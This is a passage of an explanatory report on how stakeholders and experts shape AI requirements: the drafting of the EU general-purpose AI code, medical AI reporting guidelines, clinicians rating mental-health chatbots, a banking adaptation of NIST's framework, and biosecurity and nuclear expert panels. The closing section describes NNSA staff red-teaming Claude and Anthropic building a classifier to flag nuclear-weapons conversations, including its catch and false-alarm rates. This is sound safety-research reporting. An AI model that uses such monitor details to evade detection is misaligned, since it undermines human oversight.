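Few people had objected to testing after release, so the chairs made that rule more specific. They added a "safe harbour", a promise that companies would not punish researchers who tested a model in good faith and followed the agreed rules. They also suggested measuring whether researchers got access within 30 days of asking, but by March they had dropped all such performance indicators from the code.

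The chairs also dropped a rule about internal documents in response to comments. The first draft required companies to give the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into a model's risks before it began. The chairs instead asked companies to explain their reasoning in the report.

That warning could easily have come from someone who had worked in such a company, and outside drafters might miss that kind of side effect. A charity would also find the warning hard to check. A company that just wanted to keep embarrassing documents from the regulator could make the same argument.

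The explanations in the second draft are more informative than anything JTC 21 publishes about its comments, but they usually refer only to "some respondents" or "stakeholders". A union could learn that the chairs had heard an argument like its own, but not whether its submission had affected the draft. The chairs also warned that a change made in December might not remain in the final code.

### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

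The list of risks that every company must assess became shorter, and the most disputed change was the removal of discrimination.

| Version | Risks on the mandatory list | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list |
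| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight" | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | On a separate list for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Covered only if the company identifies it as a systemic risk of its model |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that the two companies had sent to EU governments. In these papers, the companies argued in identical words that large-scale discrimination should be an optional risk. The two groups concluded that the companies had coordinated their positions, although both companies could also have copied the wording from a trade association.

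Civil society groups wanted the opposite, and objected in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that the third draft made measures against fundamental rights abuses, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also expressed "great concern" to her. A joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, CDT (2025), cited MLCommons's hazard categories as proof that companies could identify such risks in practice.

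The companies had a reasonable legal argument. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and even much weaker models can rank CVs unfairly. On that reading, discrimination is a serious problem, but one that other parts of the law should cover, such as the rules for high-risk hiring systems.

But a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks. The chairs also noted in their second draft that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard instead of separately certifying every vehicle built with them. If a model's developer does not test it for bias, dozens of hiring software companies may each have to do so,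 with less access to the model.

The change matches what Google and Microsoft requested, but others may have asked for it too, and the chairs had already suggested in December that parts of the risk list might fit better in AI Office guidelines. The evidence that companies influenced this change is therefore weaker than it is for outside testing, where the chairs linked the revision to comments.

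The final code partly reversed the campaigners' earlier losses. Each company must follow a set process to identify systemic risks beyond the mandatory four, and must consider risks to fundamental rights as part of it. The company still decides whether a particular risk counts as systemic. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, had raised this concern about the third draft, under which companies would consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable. She expected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

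### The separate meetings for companies

Model providers met the chairs in workshops that were closed to other participants. The first was on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and the fourth round was planned for late March 2025. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reportedly made up almost half of the invitation list.

Other participants had a much harder time speaking to the drafters. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews, they had to submit questions to working group meetings in advance through an app. Other participants voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. This is efficient for a meeting with hundreds of people, but it is unlikely to select a question that matters only to, say, deaf users. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments.

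They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. They also had no full list of individual participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest recalled that the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them.

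In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission justified the company workshops in advance. It explained that providers were the code's main addressees under the AI Act and that the workshops would let them talk directly to the chairs. The Act allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". The code is also voluntary, so the drafters needed to know what companies could do and what they would be willing to sign.

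This is a good reason to meet the companies, but it does not explain why civil society had to wait until the last round. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the company workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never arrived. The minutes would have let other participants answer the companies' arguments without taking up more of the chairs' time.

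The chairs said publicly that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible and had found the feedback "extremely helpful". When the chairs released the third draft, the Commission announced that they planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. The Commission did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before the group published its report.

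The campaigners also objected to the three consultants' ties to technology companies. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers. CEPS, a think tank, had the biggest technology companies among its paying members. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). This complaint was separate from the one about JTC 21.

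The drafting was least open in its last months. Participants sent their final written comments in March, and the chairs then worked on the text in private until July. In a June opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The accusation is hard to confirm or refute without a public record of those months.

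### The companies' complaints

In January 2025 Google complained privately to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. Developers were outnumbered, since the AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations and only about thirty were on the list for the company workshops. But the companies could be a small minority in the working groups and still have the best access to the drafters.

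They objected mainly to the content. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the AI Act. The American government supported them through its mission to the EU, which sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Companies fought hardest over copyright. The first draft required them to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before using another organisation's dataset. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about the dataset.

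The companies wanted different things from the code. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the third draft, praised many of the draft's changes on systemic risk, including the use of evidence from past incidents. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, so its interests differ from those of a company that sells access to its own models.

### Who signed

The chairs finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the law's duties for these models began. Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission and the member states' AI Board later endorsed the code.

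By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. Eight mostly little-known organisations had left the list and one had joined it, with no explanation on the page. The remaining signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

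*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. The drafters had moved towards the companies' positions on several points, but this did not persuade Meta, one of the largest. Apple, which had been on the workshop list, has not signed either, nor have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed must still follow the law if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

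### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering changes and imposing fines. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

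Anyone can now report a suspected violation to the AI Office, and whistleblowers and companies that build on the models have separate channels, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A rights group that lost an argument over the text can therefore still report a company that seems to ignore the provisions that stayed in. The group will often have little evidence, though, because much of what companies tell the AI Office about their models is confidential.

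Outsiders have less of a role in interpreting the code than in drafting it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The European Commission's page on the code does not mention an equivalent for civil society. The Commission's October 2026 analysis of the commitment on responsibility for risk includes a detailed checklist for companies. Such checklists affect what companies do, as does the wording of the code itself.

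### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission used the same basic method for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which it began in November 2025. Independent chairs again led working groups through successive drafts. There were two groups instead of four, and the Commission divided them by who has to act. One dealt with the duty of companies that build generative systems to put machine-readable marks in the output. The other dealt with the duty of organisations that use these systems to tell people when they publish deepfakes and some kinds of AI-written text.

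This division helps newspapers and film-makers' associations find the discussion that affects them. It also separates two groups that depend on each other. A newspaper can rely on a mark only if the company that built the system has added one.

高 reported in August 2026 that the first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, among them OpenAI. The second code has far more potential signatories because many organisations publish AI-generated content, but few develop general-purpose models.

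## How do specialists in medicine and finance shape AI requirements?

Specialists in medicine and finance usually start from a general text, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an existing research checklist, and rewrite it for their field. The result is normally voluntary, so its effect depends on whether a journal, an accreditor or a regulator asks people to follow it. In medicine, panels of a hundred or more experts have written several of these documents. In finance, more than 100 institutions helped turn NIST's framework into 230 more specific objectives.

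### Three medical guidelines

Two of the guidelines set out what researchers should report about medical AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which applies when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond reporting and recommends how to design, test and run medical AI.

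All three teams used versions of the Delphi method.

| | TRIPOD+AI | DECIDE-AI | FUTURE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 170 people in the first survey, 200 in the second | 123 people, then 138 | 18 people at the start, 117 at the end |
| Main fields | Statistics, machine learning, epidemiology, clinical work | 20 groups, from clinicians to funders | AI, clinical research, ethics, social science |
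| Rounds | Two surveys and a meeting | Two surveys and a meeting | Seven rounds and a final vote |
| Agreement needed | 70% | 80% of votes in a 16-member group | More than 90% in the first survey |
| Items | 65 candidates, 27 in the final list | 54 candidates, 27 in the final list | 55 candidates, 30 in the final list |
| Patients | Nine consulted, two at the final meeting | One of the 20 groups, and one co-author | Mentioned only among the reviewers added in round six |

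These numbers overstate how much the lists shrank. For example, the organisers of TRIPOD+AI merged related items, so its 27 items contain 52 separate parts.

An item on patients was nearly dropped from TRIPOD+AI. Under this item, researchers are asked to describe how patients and the public took part in a study, or to state that they did not. In the second survey, 69% of the 200 respondents wanted it, about two people short of the 70% threshold. Only three respondents had listed patient representation as their field.

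The steering group kept the patient item for discussion despite the vote. In April 2022 it also met nine members of a British patient and public group, its only departure from the published plan. The organisers clarified the draft in response to their comments, and two of the nine joined the final meeting of 28 people. The patient item is now number 19 on the checklist. Keeping it was probably a good decision, but it also shows that organisers can keep an item they favour despite a vote. Readers can judge the decision because Collins and colleagues published the vote and explained what they did.

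After the first survey, DECIDE-AI's organisers dropped two of their 54 candidate items, both about health economics, and added nine. The two they dropped were the only items with a median score below 7 out of 9, and many respondents thought costs belonged in a separate evaluation. The surveys were advisory, and the 16-member group made the final choice. If all 16 voted, an item needed 13 votes, so any four members could block it.

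FUTURE-AI shows how requiring agreement can make a text more general. The panel discarded several recommendations after its first survey, particularly ones that prescribed specific methods. It settled other disputes by changing the wording. For example, it replaced advice to train models on "diverse, heterogeneous data" with advice to use "representative data". In the final vote, no recommendation had more than 5% of the panel against it.

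The FUTURE-AI panel's most disputed proposals included one that would have had third parties carry out clinical evaluations. The experts judged this impractical on a large scale, especially where health services have little money. That is a serious problem, but a recommendation can allow for it, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI does by making an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Many of the panel's experts develop medical AI themselves, and a panel with more patients or hospital buyers might have preferred to recommend third-party evaluation with a similar exception.

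The FUTURE-AI recommendation on logging is closer to hospital practice than the general drafts from ISO and CEN. Lekadir and colleagues advise developers to record the system's predictions together with the clinicians' decisions, while protecting privacy. If a nurse overrode an alarm, the log would show both the prediction and the override. The panel "recommended" such a log for research prototypes and "highly recommended" it for systems in use. It did not specify that the log should include the nurse's reason for overriding the alarm.

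Individual professions can then adapt the medical text again. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers (specialists who perform ultrasound scans), several FUTURE-AI practices "translate almost verbatim" into sonographers' duties, including logging, periodic audits and checks on the quality of the system's inputs and outputs. This makes sonographers responsible for keeping the good logs that developers are obliged to provide.

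### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American non-profit whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies. In its working groups, clinicians, developers and patient advocates write guidance on subjects such as safety, fairness and transparency. In June 2024 it published a draft *Assurance Standards Guide* and took public comments for 60 days.

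People from the coalition also wanted something stronger than guidance. In "A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories" (2023), Shah and colleagues, including two federal health officials, proposed laboratories that would test medical AI against shared standards. The idea is attractive for a small rural hospital, which may have nobody able to check a vendor's figures.

The main objection is that large technology companies and leading hospitals might judge products that compete with their own. Republican members of Congress raised this concern in 2024. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told Politico that the coalition did not speak for his department.

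Vendors' influence matters more in testing than in guidance, because a hospital can ignore poor advice, but a start-up will struggle to sell a product that has failed a test in a competitor's laboratory. The coalition's defenders could argue that few other organisations have the patient data and clinical staff to run such tests. If so, the laboratories would at least need to disclose their commercial ties and let developers challenge results.

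The coalition also has a way to influence hospitals that does not depend on the health department adopting its work. In September 2025, it and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use. The guidance has seven elements, including staff training, continuous monitoring and confidential reporting of safety incidents. It is voluntary for now, but if the Joint Commission made any of it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to comply, because many rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

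### Clinicians and mental health chatbots

Clinicians have also helped decide what a chatbot should do when a user is in distress. They write example answers, rate chatbots' actual answers and advise regulators. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee advises the agency, which decides what to require.

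In "Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment" (2025), McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, but they did not reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels. The researchers judged the chatbots against the clinicians' ratings, so the quality of the test depended on the quality of those ratings.

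OpenAI used clinicians on a larger scale, reporting in "Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations" (2025) that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped it in recent months. Some of them compared more than 1,800 answers from different models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

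The 71% agreement may be less impressive than it looks. If two clinicians each approved 80% of a chatbot's answers at random, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If each approved only half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Agreement of 71% could therefore be very little beyond chance or quite a lot, depending on how many answers the clinicians approved.

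*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) measured how much three psychiatrists agreed when they rated chatbot answers using the same instructions. Their agreement scores ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30, where a score close to 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agreed perfectly. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

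Interviews with three psychiatrists, too few to represent the profession, suggested why their scores differed. Their approaches were to put immediate safety first, to try to keep the person talking, and to give more weight to the person's culture. Each is a recognisable way to treat a patient, and averaging the scores would produce a number that matches none of these approaches.

For someone writing a requirement, disagreement among clinicians matters more than the size of the panel. A rule requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line's number at the first mention of suicide favours immediate safety. A psychiatrist who wants to keep the person talking might prefer the chatbot to ask a question first. The drafters have to choose one approach or allow both, and they should record that clinicians disagreed. Better evidence could settle part of the dispute, such as by showing which approach leads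 more people to seek help.

### How banks rewrote NIST's framework

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a shared glossary. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the framework as a version of NIST's framework adapted to the operations, regulation and consumer protection needs of financial services.

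An AI Executive Oversight Group, which combined a committee of financial regulators with an industry council, ran the project. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* lists senior executives, federal and state regulators and "other key stakeholders" as participants. More than 100 financial organisations took part, from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks and insurers, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). NIST was also closely involved. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the resulting framework. KPMG, a consultancy, contributed to the framework and sells services based on it, so it has a reason to present the framework favourably.

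The only organisations the Treasury's announcements name are regulators, financial institutions and their associations. Groups that represent borrowers or account holders may have been among the other stakeholders, but the announcements do not mention any.

The institutions kept NIST's structure and added a more detailed layer beneath it. NIST divides its framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), then into categories and sub-categories. Under the sub-categories, the financial version has 230 "control objectives". Each of these describes what an organisation should achieve, and leaves it to choose the controls. The requirement to follow the law shows what the extra layer adds:

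| Level | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | NIST | The organisation has a culture of managing risk |
| GV-1 | NIST | Its policies and procedures for AI risks are in place, transparent and effective |
| GV-1.1 | NIST | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
| GV-1.1.1 | Financial sector | It builds laws, contracts and sector requirements into its AI policies and operations, keeps them up to date and checks that it complies |

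Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and a new rule requires it to give rejected applicants more specific reasons. The bank's lawyers could plausibly satisfy NIST's text by writing a memo about the rule and filing it. The financial version also requires someone to change the lending procedure and check later that the rejection letters contain the reasons. Objective GV-1.1.3 adds procedures for testing whether an AI system complies with the law, including audits and impact assessments.

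The sector's text is still quite general and does not name a law, set a deadline or specify how often to check. A reference guide gives more of the practical detail, with five example controls for each objective (1,150 in all) and examples of evidence that would show the controls work. An auditor can ask to see that evidence, but a phrase like "understood, managed, and documented" is much harder to check.

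Other objectives cover problems familiar to banks, such as dependence on outside suppliers. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) describes one on criteria for choosing another company's AI and another on monitoring the contract afterwards. A further objective is to ask "stakeholders" for their insights and use those insights to plan how to prevent harm. The summary does not specify which stakeholders, so a bank might meet this objective by consulting its own departments without consulting borrowers.

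Each organisation answers a questionnaire on six subjects, including how sensitive its data are and how much it relies on other companies' AI, and the result places it at one of four stages. An organisation at the initial stage, with no AI in critical functions, has 21 objectives to consider. Only organisations that have built AI into their whole business have to consider all 230, so a small credit union does not have to deal with the full list. General frameworks often leave users to decide which objectives apply to them, and small firms have few people to do this.

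### Who gives a sector's version force

The Treasury presented the financial framework and related guides as help with "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". Banks do not have to adopt them, and whether they do depends partly on what their supervisors expect.

In April 2026 the supervisors moved away from detailed expectations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, worked with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace its main guidance on models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI before deciding on next steps.

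The change also made the financial framework outdated within about two months. KPMG lists the supervisors' 2011 guidance on models, which the agencies had just replaced, among the texts that informed the framework. A sector's version has to be updated when its regulators change their guidance, as well as when the general text it is based on changes.

Supervisors can still influence banks through what they ask during inspections. By June 2026, they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella organisation published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

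The OCC (2026) has also produced a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the new official term, and covers agents as well as uses such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Its 16 components include testing, vendor risk, documentation and internal audit. A bank that has already collected evidence under the industry's voluntary framework should find many of the examiners' questions easier to answer, which gives it a reason to adopt that framework even if no examiner mentions it by name.

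In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They wanted lawmakers to bring agentic AI under closer control, which federal agencies had left out of their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

In medicine, much of the pressure to follow AI reporting checklists comes from journals. Researchers need to publish, and an editor can refuse a paper until they complete the checklist. Editors from *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, and an official from the British medicines regulator co-wrote two of these checklists, TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI. Because they helped write the checklists they could enforce, they are less likely to find them unworkable later. Researchers can also use a checklist to assess studies without an editor's help. For example, *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*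 scored studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, by how many DECIDE-AI items they reported.

A journal editor can't enforce a reporting checklist on a company that never publishes a study of its product. A hospital accreditor could set requirements for that company's customers, and a medicines regulator could set them for the product itself, so the dispute over the Coalition for Health AI matters much more than a dispute over a journal's checklist would.

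### Self-selected panels

Critics can fairly object that these specialists choose one another. DECIDE-AI's steering group recommended 83 of the 123 people who completed its first survey. FUTURE-AI began with 18 people from five European medical imaging projects, and they had written 55 recommendations before anyone else joined. About 90% of respondents to TRIPOD+AI's second survey were from Europe or North America, and one was from Africa.

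DECIDE-AI shares seven of its 23 named authors with TRIPOD+AI, and Gary Collins, a professor at Oxford's Centre for Statistics in Medicine, is an author of all three guidelines. This overlap helps keep the documents consistent, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

One reply is that a panel like this exists to collect knowledge and does not need to represent the public. Few people understand both clinical trials and machine learning, and the quickest way to find them is to ask others who do. DECIDE-AI's organisers also limited the bias this can cause by choosing their 20 stakeholder groups before they recruited anyone, and 21 people in the first survey had approached the steering group themselves. The medical teams published far more about who took part than JTC 21 does, so outsiders can see who was missing.

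This is convincing for technical questions, such as how to report missing data, but less so when the panel has to decide what is worth the effort, as with third-party evaluation. Organisers often respond by inviting a wider group, but they tend to do it late. FUTURE-AI brought in 44 more experts, including patient advocates, in its sixth round, after the others had drafted the paper. The newcomers could vote and comment on each recommendation, but people who join that late can more easily correct the recommendations than decide which ones to include.

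In finance, the participants were mostly the organisations that would have to apply the framework. They know which controls a bank can manage, but they have little reason to look for risks that fall on others. Public consultation can bring in people who do. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, responded to one held by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. Its *Response to Consultation* praised the board's list of AI risks as comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification matters because banks that each manage their own model well could still cause a crash together, for example if they all used the same model and it led them to sell at the same time.

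### Too many versions of one rule

Sector-specific requirements can also multiply compliance work. A company that sells one document-reading model to hospitals, banks and schools may have to describe the same tests in three formats. In medicine alone, Collins and colleagues list eight reporting guidelines for AI studies, two of which were still in preparation when they wrote.

Some of this division is useful because a research team normally needs only one guideline at a time. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that DECIDE-AI covers the first use on patients, while two other guidelines cover the plan for a later trial and the report of its results. The health economics items that DECIDE-AI dropped also have their own guideline. TRIPOD+AI reduced the number of documents by replacing the 2015 version, and its organisers tell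 researchers to stop using the old checklist.

A shared structure also helps. Because the financial framework keeps NIST's numbering, a supplier can see that GV-1.1.1 belongs under GV-1.1 and reuse what it wrote for a customer in another sector. When two texts are structured differently, someone can publish a crosswalk, a table that matches their clauses. NIST has a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. It matches NIST's text on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs to the standard's clauses on assessing and treating AI risk.

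A crosswalk shows that two clauses cover the same subject, but a company that meets one may not meet the other. Because "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, a bank could follow every link in the crosswalk and still overlook the harm to an applicant its model wrongly rejected.

American banks may have more trouble reconciling their supervisors' documents than following the sector framework. The industry's questionnaire assigns a stage to the whole institution, while the OCC's framework sets out risk tiers for AI systems and agents, and the state agencies have published their own tiers. So a bank might have to classify the same loan model several times. The regulators could avoid some of this repetition by agreeing on common tiers, since many of them already worked together in the group that produced the sector framework.

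## How are experts consulted when their knowledge is dangerous or illegal to share?

The medical panels could publish their votes and the reasons for their changes. A virologist advising on how an AI system might help someone start an epidemic has to be more careful, because a detailed answer could help an attacker. In child safety, the law bars almost everyone from handling the material that specialists want to stop AI systems from producing.

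Agencies and companies rely on small vetted panels, government specialists with security clearance, and private agreements. They often publish the general rules and restrict the details. This keeps dangerous information from people who might misuse it, but also from people who might find a mistake.

### NIST's open consultations

NIST began with an ordinary open consultation. Its *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (October 2024) asked for advice on the responsible development of models that can analyse or design chemical and biological structures. Anyone could reply, so the experts selected themselves. Public health specialists replied in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), and biological engineers replied in EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). AI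 companies replied through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2024). NIST said only that the replies might inform its approach to biosecurity.

NIST was drafting voluntary guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of AI models. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. All comments on the second draft were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a biologist who had thought of a new danger had good reason not to mention it.

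The chemical and biological appendix suggests that developers assess what their model can do, while government agencies tell them who might try to misuse it and how. Developers would also choose domain experts to help them, ideally a group that knows both the science and national security. NIST suggests consulting these experts through a structured procedure, such as the Delphi method, and recording where they agree and disagree.

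The appendix also suggests that a developer might publish information such as its general method and how it found and organised its experts. It suggests that the developer consider sharing other information, including detailed scenarios and the risk estimates for each one, only with a limited group. A developer could, for example, announce that nine specialists in virology and security had assessed twelve scenarios and disagreed sharply about two. Readers could then judge whether the panel was suitable, but they would lack the details needed to judge its conclusions.

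The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes to NIST's guidance that were in line with the center's earlier feedback, and the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Neither account proves that the group's advice caused the changes. NIST's page still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum's biology panels

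The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, chooses its own experts. It draws on its members' biosecurity staff and on outside specialists in fields such as virology and pandemic preparedness. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Forum publishes material on biosecurity only after domain experts have reviewed it for information hazards, meaning details that could help someone cause harm, and attention hazards, meaning publicity that could give someone the idea.

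The panels have produced a series of short briefs. The first sorted biosafety tests into types, with input from what the Frontier Model Forum called a diverse group of external experts. Another, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes an emerging consensus that a model becomes capable enough to need further checks or safeguards when it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help than other resources do in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon.

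The companies' policies differ in what they compare the model with. These were three of them in May 2025:

| Company | Whom the model might help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person without expertise in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific education | Online resources from 2023 |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |

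The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose 4% of novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the tools of 2021, 8% with the tools of 2026, and 12% with a new model. The model triples their success rate compared with 2021, but raises it by only half compared with 2026. Fixing the baseline year stops companies from comparing each model with a more capable predecessor and concluding that little has changed. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as other tools improve, and the Forum left the choice open.

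The experts' discussions probably helped the companies understand one another's policies. They are weak evidence that outsiders changed those policies, because the Forum found the common threshold in documents its members had already published. The brief also doesn't name the experts, and mentions only that people from universities, industry and government took part.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends who should see the results of biosafety tests:

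| Audience | What it should normally see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, an outline of the method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Those who need the information to act on it, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets |

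The Forum suggests that a developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

The Frontier Model Forum later used the same method for guidance on safeguards, possibly with the same experts. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) draws on discussions with specialists from inside and outside the Forum. So does its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which covers risks that testers may miss if they examine an AI agent and a biological tool separately.

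### How the US nuclear agency works with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has specialists whom a company could not easily replace, and much of what they know is classified. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they began testing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of such a model in a top secret environment.

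Anthropic later described how the two sides turned that work into a control:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to make Claude misbehave.
2. They wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.
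4. Anthropic ran invented conversations through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and the company made corrections and repeated the test.

There were more than 300 invented conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using them meant that the agency did not have to reveal classified information and the company did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

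The company published the headline results but not the list. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were concerning. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a problem with false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

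A false alarm rate of 1% would matter in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If 100 in a million conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations as a group, correctly classified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

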